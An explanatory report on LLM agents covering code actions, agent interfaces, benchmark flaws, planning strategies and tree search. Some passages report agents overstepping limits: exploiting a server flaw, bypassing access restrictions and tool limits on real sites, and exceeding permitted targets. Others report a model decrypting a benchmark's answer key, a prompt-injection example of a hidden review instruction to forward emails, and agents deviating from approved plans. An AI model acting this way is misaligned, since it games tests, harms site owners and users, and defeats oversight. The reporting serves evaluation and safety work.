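Suppose the shop's owner wants to know which members paid full price in November. An agent that can run Python could write:

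```python
for order in load_orders(month="2026-11"):
    if order.is_member and order.discount == 0:
        print(order.id, order.total)
```

With a tool that opens one order at a time, the same job on 400 orders would take 400 tool calls, and every order would pass through the context. The program contains the loop and the condition, so it needs only one call and returns only the orders that meet the condition. The agent can also save a result under a name and use it in its next program without copying it out as text.

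*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, a method in which the agent acts by writing short Python programs that can call its tools as functions. On 82 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 74.4% of the time with Python, 52.4% with JSON tool calls and 53.7% with a plain-text format. It also needed fewer turns with Python, averaging 5.5 against 7.6 with JSON. Python gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models in the study. The tasks suited Python because they were designed to require combinations of tools.

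Running code still has an advantage over using a browser in late 2026, mostly because it costs less. When Artificial Analysis repeated its office tasks with a tool for running code instead of a browser, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher. The cost per attempt fell from $0.17 to $0.087 for GPT-6.1 Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Claude Opus 5.5. On a set of longer banking tasks, code cost about 80% less than the browser for Terra and 90% less for GPT-6 Luna. The comparison favours code because the agents had direct access to the files, which an agent wouldn't have when dealing with a shop that offers its customers only a website.

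Running a program also gives exact feedback. If the code looks up a label that doesn't exist, Python stops and prints the type of error, the missing label and the line number. When an agent clicks a button and nothing happens, it gets no explanation. But code can run without an error and still be wrong, as with the shop's program that charged members the full price. A loop with a mistake can also damage 400 records as quickly as it can read them, so harnesses usually run an agent's code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to the rest of the machine.

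### The repair cycle and interfaces built for agents

Coding agents mostly work in a cycle. They edit a file, run the program or its tests, read the error and revise the edit. An experiment from 2024 gives a rough measure of how much this helps. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, who built SWE-agent, tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports:

| How GPT-4 Turbo worked | Bugs fixed |
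|---|---|
| Wrote one repair from files that a search program had selected, without running anything | 2.7% |
| Worked in a loop with an ordinary Linux shell | 11.0% |
| Worked in a loop with SWE-agent's interface | 18.0% |

The first increase reflects more than access to error messages, because the agent in the loop could also choose which files to read. The second is due to the interface alone. Yang and colleagues argued that a language model is a new kind of computer user that needs its own tools, much as human programmers use specialised editors. They called these tools an agent-computer interface.

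Its features are fairly ordinary. The file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. The score fell from 18.0% to 12.7% when the viewer showed the whole file, and to 14.3% when it showed only 30 lines. The editor checked the syntax of each change and rejected broken ones with an explanation. Without this check, the score was 15.0%. The search tool returned a concise list of all matching files. When it instead stepped through the matches one by one, as a human's editor does, the score fell to 12.0%, lower than with no special search tool (15.7%), because the agent tended to go through every match and use up its budget.

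The syntax check mattered because mistakes made further mistakes more likely. About half of the runs on the full benchmark included at least one rejected edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance dropped to 57.2% after one failed edit.

Stronger models depend less on such help. The same group later published mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python that give the model only a shell. Claude Opus 4.5 solved roughly 74% of SWE-bench Verified with it. On other tasks the harness still makes a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the neutral one that the organisers provide for all models.

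Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists each model with its harness in an index of coding ability. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code led the index with 70 points, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex had 67.

### Four benchmarks and their faults

**WebArena** (2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a site for sharing code and a few others, running on the researchers' own machines. An agent might have to find out what a customer spent last year, or post a question in the right part of the forum. The grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer if the task is to find information, and a program inspects the resulting page or database if the task is to change something. The first GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of the tasks, and people completed 78.2%.

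Automatic answer checking has been both too lenient and too strict. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that WebArena had accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey when the correct answer was 63 minutes. Shahnovsky and Dror point out that an agent that finds four of the five reviews a task asks for scores zero, the same as one that finds none. ServiceNow, a software company, has since released a corrected version called WebArena Verified. *BrowserArena* (2025), a paper on a competing platform, objects that a handful of self-hosted sites can't represent the variety of the web.

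**BrowseComp** (2025), from OpenAI, tests only how well agents find information online. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find, because the question writers started from a fact and worked backwards to obscure clues. A model compares the agent's answer with the reference answer. People gave up on about 71% of the questions after two hours of searching. OpenAI's first Deep Research agent answered 51.5% correctly.

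The main fault of testing agents on the open web is that the answers can leak. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice suspected that a question came from a test and worked out which one. Both times it then found the encrypted answer key online and wrote a program to decrypt it. In nine other cases it came across answers that others had published. Correcting for all eleven cases lowered its score only from 86.8% to 86.6%, but a benchmark on the open web gets easier to cheat on as more people write about it.

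**OSWorld** (2024) has 369 tasks on a real desktop computer, such as changing a browser setting or moving figures from a document into a spreadsheet. A script then checks the files or settings. People completed 72.4% of the tasks. Some tasks relied on live websites that later changed, so correct work was marked as failed. A repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, came out in July 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. It also estimated that an agent could do about 15% of them using only a command line, so the score is a loose measure of skill with a mouse and screen.

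**SWE-bench Verified** (2024) contains 500 bug reports from 12 Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the repair, and the grader runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Human programmers had screened all 500 tasks for fairness, but many still had faults. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce parts of the original repairs from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

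| Benchmark | People | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 78.2% | GPT-5.4: 67.3% on WebArena Verified (March 2026) |
| BrowseComp | 29% solved within two hours | GPT-5.4 Pro: 89.3% (March 2026) |
| OSWorld | 72.4% | GPT-5.4: 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified (March 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | – | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% (September 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | Claude Mythos Preview: 93.9% (April 2026) |

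The spring scores are probably a minimum for late 2026, because the models have improved since. SWE-bench Verified is saturated. If about 16% of its tasks reject correct repairs, a model can hardly get past 84% on skill alone, so a score of 93.9% probably means the model memorized some of the original repairs. OSWorld-Verified no longer separates the best agents from people, and BrowseComp leaves little room for improvement. Artificial Analysis describes other public browser benchmarks as near saturation for frontier models.

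Developers have moved on to harder benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra needs about 40 minutes for an average OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. Scores on OSWorld 2.0 don't measure progress since the original OSWorld, because the tasks are different.

### The study behind a September 2026 headline

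Those scores are hard to reconcile with TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (September 2026). It reported that none of the 45 agents in a study scored the full 20 points, that Claude for Chrome scored highest with 18, and that agents were weakest at purchases, averaging 0.43 points out of 2.

The study comes from Decodo, a company that sells tools for large-scale collection of website data. According to *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026), Decodo gave each product up to two points for each of ten functions, based on how clearly the vendor's public material documented it, and then tested selected claims. In an opinion piece for The Next Web, Decodo refers to a "documentation score" and says that it tested only a handful of the boldest claims.

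The score of 0.43 out of 2 mostly reflects how few vendors document a working checkout, not how often agents complete one. Six products got full marks for documenting one. The hands-on tests are more worrying but too few to generalise from. One agent, which Decodo doesn't name, completed two of ten real tasks. The agent with the best documentation score got stuck on complicated layouts and couldn't get past a simple CAPTCHA, the puzzle a site uses to keep out automated visitors. Decodo argues that many such failures are problems of access instead of reasoning, which is plausible, but the company sells access and so has an interest in that explanation.

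The documentation is better evidence about safeguards. Lagonsin reports that 35 of the products were described as carrying out multi-step tasks, and that the documentation for 51% of these included no point at which the agent asks the user before doing something irreversible. Some may ask anyway, but a buyer can't tell from the documentation.

### Why live sites are different

An agent's mistaken purchase may be impossible to undo on a live site, whereas a test site's database can be reset. Xiao and colleagues train agents on simulated pages partly for this reason, and partly because live sites can load slowly or block automated visitors. Their simulator predicts the next page from the goal and the history of pages and actions. An agent can learn from it how checkouts usually work, but not whether a particular shop has an item in stock. Training on these simulated pages raised the WebArena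 score of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, by about 9 points, to roughly the level of the much older GPT-4o.

Live websites also have obstacles that test sites leave out. *BrowserArena* collects tasks from users, runs pairs of agents on the open web and has people mark the steps that went wrong. It found that agents repeatedly had trouble with CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and going directly to a web address. ClawBench, a set of 153 everyday tasks on live sites, intercepts the final submission so that no real order or job application goes through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 33% of them, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车* (2026). In a test of shopping agents that the payment company Visa published in November 2026, the agents failed nearly half the time, according to Roberts's *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (2026). Agents based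 on Gemini and Muse did best. Different models and harnesses explain part of the gap between these results and the 98% on office work, but the gap is large enough that a high score on a closed test is not good evidence that an agent can handle an unfamiliar checkout page.

An attacker can also put instructions in a live page, which is called prompt injection. For example, a product review might contain hidden instructions for any visiting agent to forward the user's emails. The review enters the same context as the user's request, and although the harness marks it as a tool result, this doesn't guarantee that the model will treat it only as information. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an automated attacker with many attempts succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards in the browser. The company called that a meaningful risk, since an agent may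 visit thousands of pages.

Agents' mistakes can affect people who never chose to use one, and agents can leak their users' data to websites. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) found 30 vulnerabilities in eight browser agents. Some agents had disabled browser privacy features, and some entered sensitive personal details into forms without being asked. Website owners often can't tell whether a visitor is an agent. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* notes that there are no established standards for how agents should behave on the web, that most don't disclose by default that they are AI, and that at least six use techniques designed to make them look like human visitors.

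Developers' own tests have caused such side effects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it shouldn't have, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

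Most of these actions make sense as steps towards a goal. An agent that looks for a way around a blocked page is doing the same thing that makes it useful when a folder is missing or a test fails. The agent may see both a technical fault and a deliberate restriction as an error message, and rewarding it for finishing the task encourages it to get past either one.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It notified the agencies concerned and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders during testing, but the tests no longer include the live web, where customers use the agents.

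Training may make models less likely to exceed their permissions in the first place. OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

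## Is it better to write a plan first or to decide step by step?

A written plan helps an agent keep track of its goal, and someone can check the plan before the agent acts. If a coding agent had shown the shop's owner its plan for fixing the broken discount, the owner could have pointed out that the rate comes from a settings file. An agent that decides step by step gives the owner no plan to check, but it can use what it learns from each action, such as the rate of 0 that appeared when it ran a line of code.

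### What a look is worth

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the discount formula is wrong and a 40% chance that the label is, and that each fault needs its own repair. A plan that commits to one repair can succeed at most 60% of the time. An agent that opens the files before it chooses can succeed every time. In general, let *x* be what the agent might find, p(*x*) the probability of finding it, and S(*a*, *x*) the chance that a course of action *a* then succeeds. Whatever the numbers are,

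maxₐ Σₓ p(*x*) · S(*a*, *x*) ≤ Σₓ p(*x*) · maxₐ S(*a*, *x*)

The left side of the inequality is the success rate of the best single plan, and the right side is the success rate of an agent that looks before it chooses. The two are equal when the same course of action is best whatever the agent finds, including when there is nothing left to find out. The inequality leaves out the time and other resources that looking takes, and it assumes that the agent chooses well afterwards.

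Real agents may not choose well. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, wrote 50 planning problems in plain English, such as stacking blocks or assigning patients to hospital beds. Behind each one was a hidden description in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, which determined whether an action was allowed. Some systems had to write the whole plan at once. Others acted through tools, some of which inspected the current state while others changed it. An acting agent could read the full task with four calls, write a complete plan privately and carry it out within its budget. In principle, then, it could always match a planner built on the same model. All four models did worse when acting:

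| Model | Best result with the whole plan first | Best result acting step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

These are shares of the 40 solvable tasks. The comparison uses the best of six ways of prompting a planner but the best of only three agent designs, which could favor the planners. However, the simplest planner also beat the simplest agent for every model. The agents could check the current state before acting, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. About two thirds of their runs on solvable tasks ended with an action the rules didn't allow.

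In this experiment, a single illegal action ended the run, whereas a coding agent would get an error message and try again. The task description also contained every relevant fact, so the agents could learn nothing new by acting. And the models were older ones without training in long reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that such models often committed to an action before thinking the problem through, but not that planning first is better in general.

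### To-do lists, short plans and replanning

Most designs in use fall between a fixed plan and no plan. A common one is a to-do list that the agent can revise. For the discount repair, it might contain "reproduce the failure", "find the cause", "fix it" and "run all the tests". "Find the cause" doesn't commit the agent to any one file, and when the agent discovers that the invoicing program uses the same label, it can add "check the invoices". If the harness stores the list outside the context and puts it back after each compaction, the list also keeps the goal from being lost in a poor summary.

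In another design, the agent plans only up to the point where it will learn something important. An agent buying a lamp can plan to search for it, open the product page and read the delivery date. It plans the checkout once it knows whether the lamp is in stock.

An agent can also write a complete plan and replace it only when something unexpected happens. This saves model calls as long as the plan works, but something has to detect the surprise. A harness can easily detect a rejected action, but it is harder to detect that a step ran normally and had an unexpected result. Including the expected result of each step in the plan helps. For example, the agent could write "expect a wrong formula" next to "open the pricing file", and finding a correct formula would then be a clear reason to replan.

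### A direct comparison on the web

Shahnovsky and Dror compared a step-by-step agent with their own agent, which plans in advance, on all 812 WebArena tasks. Both agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and could take up to 30 steps. The reported success rates were 38.41% for the step-by-step agent and 36.29% for the planning agent.

To see how the agents worked as well as whether they succeeded, Shahnovsky and Dror did 794 of the tasks themselves and recorded every step. They then calculated five measures, using a language model to judge whether two steps meant the same thing:

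| Measure | What it counts | Step by step | Plan in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step success | Steps in the human's run that the agent also took | 82% | 58% |
| Recovery | Departures from the human's route after which the agent rejoined it | 36% | 31% |
| Element accuracy | Steps on which the agent did what it had just announced | 82% | 89% |
| Repetitiveness | Actions that did not repeat the one before | 79% | 81% |
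| Partial success | Required items in the answer, for tasks that ask for several | 22% | 12% |

The 89% for element accuracy only measures whether the agent's actions match what it said it would do. An agent that announces a wrong click and then makes it is scored as correct, so the figure is weak evidence that planning helps. Step success is more informative, although it penalises an agent for taking a different route that works equally well.

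In one task, an agent that planned first had to find out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. It wrote its plan before opening the directions form, and the plan left out the step of switching the map site to walking. A person looking at the site notices that it isn't set to walking and changes the setting. Planning first also led to longer runs, averaging 20.2 steps, compared with 15.0 for the step-by-step agent and 7.9 for the humans.

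The 2.1-point difference in success could be due to chance. The overall rates are also doubtful, because the paper's rates for the five sites range from 2.5% to 13%, and no average of those can reach 38%. The site rates add up to roughly 38% or 39% for each agent, so the overall rates may mistakenly be sums rather than averages. In that case, both agents completed about 8% of the tasks.

### Is choosing step by step a breadth-first search?

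Shahnovsky and Dror also compare each type of agent to a classical search method: step-by-step agents to breadth-first search, plan-in-advance agents to depth-first search, and tree-search agents to best-first search.

Step-by-step agents are closer to greedy search, which takes whatever looks best now, than to breadth-first search. Breadth-first search keeps a list of every state it has found but not yet explored, and it examines everything one step from the start before anything two steps away. If every page offers ten clicks, it visits 10 pages at the first level, 100 at the second and 1,000 at the third, while a step-by-step agent visits three pages in three steps. Shahnovsky and Dror themselves write that such agents discard the alternatives once they have acted. The agent can still press the back button, but nothing guarantees that it will ever try the other clicks, so it may miss the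 shortest route, which breadth-first search is guaranteed to find.

The depth-first label fits a little better, since a complete plan follows one branch to its end. But depth-first search returns from a dead end to the last untried branch, and a fixed plan has no other branch to try. Only the best-first label fits well, because tree-search agents keep a list of unexplored options and explore the most promising one next.

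### Do agents follow the plans they write?

Approving a plan gives a person control only if the agent then follows it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model chose one of four kinds of plan and wrote it out:

- a **predefined** plan, which stays fixed
- a **sequential** plan, which the agent revises as results come in
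- a **hierarchical** plan, which splits the task into subgoals for separate workers
- a **search** plan, which tries several complete plans and keeps the best result.

The plan then went into the context of an ordinary step-by-step agent. On household tasks (ALFWorld), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and web tasks (Mind2Web), the agents carried out all the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On WebArena they did so in 42% to 68%. Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. In the household tasks, they followed between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only between 5% and 21% of those with six or seven.

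Some of that decline occurs because every extra step is another chance to depart from the plan. The percentages are also rough, because the program that matched actions to plans agreed only weakly with human readers, who agreed just as weakly with one another. An agent can be right to leave its plan, as the one repairing the discount was when it found that the formula was correct. But this is a problem for a person who approved the plan and assumes that the agent is following it.

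Oota and colleagues then built a separate harness for each kind of plan, so that software enforced the structure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had these success rates:

| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | WebArena | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no written plan | 44.0% | 45.5% | 38.4% |
| Step by step, plan in the context | 48.0% | 47.2% | 36.0% |
| Predefined plan, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
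| Sequential plan, enforced | 63.3% | 38.9% | 39.5% |
| Hierarchical plan, enforced | 84.0% | 53.7% | 44.2% |
| Search over plans, enforced | 91.8% | 58.0% | 40.0% |

Just putting a plan in the context made little difference. Making the agent follow a single list of steps helped in the household tasks but hurt on WebArena, where the next page is harder to predict. Splitting the task into subgoals helped on all three benchmarks. Search runs several complete plans, which gives it extra attempts, so Oota and colleagues also gave the step-by-step agent three attempts and had the same judge pick the best. Search still led by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 points on WebArena, depending on the model. But search needs an environment that the harness can reset, which rules out most live websites.

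The evidence for replanning is mixed. Across the three models and four benchmarks, the revised plan beat the fixed one in 7 of 12 comparisons and lost in the other 5. Revision helped all three models in the household tasks. In the software repairs, it helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash slightly, but Qwen3.6-35B scored 30.3% with the fixed plan and 23.9% with the revised one, perhaps because a weaker model can replace a sound plan with a worse one.

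Good plans were also hard to recognize by reading them. A language model scored the household plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between its scores and success never exceeded 0.18. The agents were poor at choosing the right kind of plan for a task, since shuffling their choices at random between tasks would have worked about as well.

### How far ahead should an agent commit?

An agent that lacks some facts can either plan only as far as it knows, or guess the rest and plan all the way to the goal. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared the two approaches in a navigation game with nine rooms. The agent knows which room it is in and which room contains a coin, but not how the rooms connect. A cautious agent moves into a neighbouring room, sees where it leads and plans the next stretch. A bold agent guesses the missing connections,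 plans the whole route and replans when the game rejects a move.

In some runs the bold agents also received hints, such as that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83% of the maps. The table gives the average number of failed attempts and model calls per problem, over 100 problems:

| Model | Bold, no hints | Bold, with hints | Cautious, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 3.10 failed, 4.09 calls | 1.47 failed, 2.47 calls | 0.03 failed, 4.23 calls |
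| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.69 failed, 3.68 calls | 1.51 failed, 2.51 calls | 0.09 failed, 4.43 calls |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.61 failed, 3.61 calls | 1.62 failed, 2.62 calls | 0.00 failed, 4.45 calls |

Nearly every agent eventually found the coin, so the difference is in how many calls they made and how many failures they had. Without hints, committing to a longer plan saved less than one call per problem and caused about three failures. With hints, it saved around 40% of the calls and still caused about one and a half failures. The cautious agents never received the hints, so part of that saving comes from the extra information rather than the longer plan.

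Common sense can take the place of hints. In a simulated home, for example, an agent might guess that slippers are in the bedroom. Bold planning there reduced DeepSeek-Flash's calls from 5.69 to 3.81 but raised its failures from 1.33 to 2.83. Qwen3.8-27B's calls fell from 5.89 to 3.67, while its failures rose from 0.14 to 2.67.

Bold plans carry two further risks. One is relying too heavily on hints. Models that translated the navigation game into PDDL treated the hints almost as facts, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes wrote down a likely connection even after seeing that it was absent. All the hints were accurate, so the experiment doesn't measure the damage from wrong ones. The other is that a wrong guess can go unnoticed for a while. In 20% of the bold agents' planning rounds, a move led to a different room from the one in the plan, but the agent carried on. Almost all of these rounds ended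 with a rejected move later in the same plan.

Huang and colleagues also tried agents that started boldly and turned cautious after a certain number of failures. With hints, these agents averaged about one failure and 2.7 to 3.0 calls, which is a reasonable compromise if a failure does little harm. A rejected move in the game changes nothing, unlike a wrong order in a real shop.

### Let the model propose and a checker verify

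Planning researchers have long had software that can check a plan with certainty. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models should propose plans and leave the checking to such software.

Because a model uses the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question, the researchers doubted that it could be reasoning its way to an answer. They suspected that it was recalling plans similar to ones in its training data. Results on PlanBench, a benchmark that some of them had helped to build, seemed to confirm this. Its Blocksworld tasks involve rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 tasks without being shown an example, but it solved only one when the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, which doesn't change the logic of the tasks.

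They also argued that models can't fix this by checking their own work, because a system that recalls plans has no special ability to recognise a correct one. In a graph-colouring test, GPT-4's self-criticism made the results worse because the model rejected correct answers it had already found.

In an alternative called LLM-Modulo, the model writes a candidate plan and outside checkers test it. For a problem in PDDL, a program called VAL checks that each action's preconditions hold and that the final state meets the goal. If the plan fails, the model receives the error and tries again. Any plan that passes is correct as long as the problem description is, but the model may never propose one that passes. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a delivery domain called Logistics, but only about 10% in Blocksworld with misleading names.

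One objection to the first step of the argument is that a model can write more tokens when a problem is harder. Kambhampati and colleagues replied that asking a model to reason step by step had done little to improve its planning. That was true of the models they tested, but later models learned during training to reason at length.

### The record since 2024

The change began with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI introduced in 2024. In *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2025), o1 solved 99.2% of a set of Blocksworld tasks, and the smaller o1-mini solved 48.3%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that o1 still couldn't plan reliably on harder problems and usually wrote an incoherent plan when no solution existed.

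PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, so they say little about the strongest models now. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new and much harder tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models received the PDDL description and had no tools. VAL checked every plan. For comparison, classical planning programs had 30 minutes per task:

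| Solver | Tasks solved, meaningful names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when random strings replaced the names, which is hard to explain as recall. Its written reasoning shows that it still identified four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped with those. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total.

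The argument for an outside checker has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and a plan with several hundred steps is too long for a person to check by eye. Models, at least older ones, are also poor at recognising impossible tasks. In the experiment by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, systems declared an unsolvable task unsolvable in only 8.9% of attempts.

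### Handing the planning to a classical planner

A model can also translate the request into PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems, and leave a classical planning program to find the plan. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) points out that this separates understanding the request from solving the problem.

The planner's guarantee depends on an accurate description of the task. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists typical errors in these descriptions, such as undeclared objects and missing starting facts. The planner often exposes these by rejecting the file or finding no solution, and the model can then correct them. But the planner can't detect a consistent description of the wrong task. If the model leaves out the rule that all other tests must still pass, the planner can return a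 plan that breaks them. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six current models translate goals that video-game testers had written informally. They report significant progress, with occasional failures due to ambiguous wording and to limits in how the game's world was represented.

Having the model translate a task into PDDL for a planner can work worse than letting it plan directly, particularly in a small world that the agent discovers as it goes. In the simulated home of Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-Flash completed 98% to 100% of the tasks when it wrote the actions itself, but 63% to 75% when it wrote PDDL. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 100% to between 26% and 30%. Writing PDDL also took at least 48 times as many output tokens. In the navigation game, the cautious version of DeepSeek-Flash often left the agent's old location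 in the file after the agent had moved, so the planner solved the problem from the wrong room.

Classical planners are most attractive for large problems whose rules stay the same, such as deliveries between fixed depots. Someone can check the description of the rules once and reuse it every day. The planner often needs only seconds on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues add that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest possible plan.

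### When each approach wins

Deciding step by step works best when the important facts appear only along the way, as in debugging or on an unfamiliar website. Shahnovsky and Dror give the example of a dashboard for deploying software, where a deployment may take several minutes and the agent can't assume it will succeed. They recommend advance plans for structured work, such as publishing a scheduled post in a content management system. In their own experiment, however, the agent with a plan did worse than the step-by-step agent on the content management site.

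Writing a plan first is better when the agent already has the facts and the order of the steps matters. It is also better when a person has to approve the work, as long as the harness enforces the plan. Oota and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can't be relied on to follow a plan just because it is in the context.

If the agent has to guess, the consequences of a wrong guess matter most. Huang and colleagues suggest planning boldly on a website with a familiar structure, where the agent can undo a wrong click, and cautiously in a laboratory, where a wrong step may ruin the experiment. They haven't tested this advice outside their two simulated worlds.

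Many real tasks need both approaches at different stages. Suppose the shop wants an agent to move its order records to a new database. The agent can begin step by step, with read-only access, to find out which programs use the old database and which records have missing fields. Once it has these facts, a complete plan is worth writing, because the remaining steps are predictable and some are hard to undo. A program can test the plan on a copy of the data, and the owner can approve it. If the real run departs from the plan, the harness should stop and request approval again, since the owner has approved only the original steps.

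## Does searching over possible actions before acting help?

Tree search explores several continuations, scores them and pursues the most promising, while keeping the alternatives that a step-by-step agent would discard. This can catch mistakes whose effects appear only a few steps later. But it takes many more model calls and requires a way to see an action's result without committing to it.

### How a tree search works

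In the discount repair, the agent could respond to the mismatched labels by renaming the one in the settings file, changing the pricing file or rewriting the formula. A tree-search agent can explore all three:

1. The model proposes a few actions.
2. The harness tries each action in a separate copy of the project, or a model predicts the result.
3. A scorer rates each new state. It can be a test suite, or a language model that estimates the chance of success.
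4. The harness continues from promising states and passes the later scores back to the actions that led there.
5. When the search budget runs out, the agent takes the action with the best score.

Renaming the label in the settings file makes the failing test pass, so it looks good after one step. But if a later test run shows that the invoices are broken, the harness lowers the rename's score.

Each state in the search is a node of the tree, and each action is a branch. Best-first search always continues from the unexplored node with the highest score. If the rename scores 0.7 and the change to the pricing file scores 0.6, it explores the rename first. When the invoice test fails and the score of the rename's branch drops to 0.2, it explores the pricing change.

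A single score can be wrong, so Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method behind game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, averages many. Each round has four phases. The program follows branches down from the present state (selection), adds new actions where the tree ends (expansion), estimates how things turn out from there (simulation), and updates the averages along the path (backpropagation). In the selection phase, the usual rule is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds for trees. It picks the action with the highest value of

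Q(*s*, *a*) + *c* · √(ln N(*s*) / N(*s*, *a*))

Here Q(*s*, *a*) is the average score of the paths that took action *a* in state *s*, which estimates the action value. N(*s*) is the number of visits to the state, and N(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search took that action there. The square root is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant *c* sets its size.

Suppose the search has visited a state ten times. It tried changing the pricing file seven times, with an average score of 0.6, and renaming the label three times, with an average of 0.5. With *c* = 1, the total is 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 for the pricing file and 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38 for the rename, so the search tries the rename again despite its lower average. If this path scores 0.1, the rename's average falls to 0.4. The totals are then 1.19 for the pricing file and 1.17 for the rename, so the search returns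 to the pricing file.

A game program can estimate a position by playing random moves until somebody wins. Random clicks rarely complete a task on a website, so agents usually have a model score the state instead. These scores are then passed back to earlier steps in the search. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends passing back the highest score for code with reliable tests, where one working solution is enough, and the average when scores are noisy.

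The cost grows quickly. With three actions at each of five steps, the full tree has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 nodes below the starting point, against five actions for a step-by-step agent. At ten steps it has 88,572. Practical searches therefore explore only a small part of the tree. They also have to pay for the scoring. Wei and colleagues approximate the total computation as

2 · P_policy · T_policy + 2 · P_scorer · T_scorer + the cost of running checks

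where P is a model's size in parameters and T is the number of tokens it processes. A large model that scores every node can easily cost more than the model that proposes the actions.

### Early search agents

Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method from some of the researchers behind ReAct, applied search to written reasoning. The model wrote several possible next steps and rated them, and a breadth-first or depth-first search extended the best. Trying a step used tokens but changed nothing outside the model. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), from later that year, used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by both the model's own judgement and feedback from an environment. In 2024 Koh and colleagues used best-first search for web agents. A language model scored each page, and to return to an earlier page, the harness reset the environment and replayed the actions that led to it.

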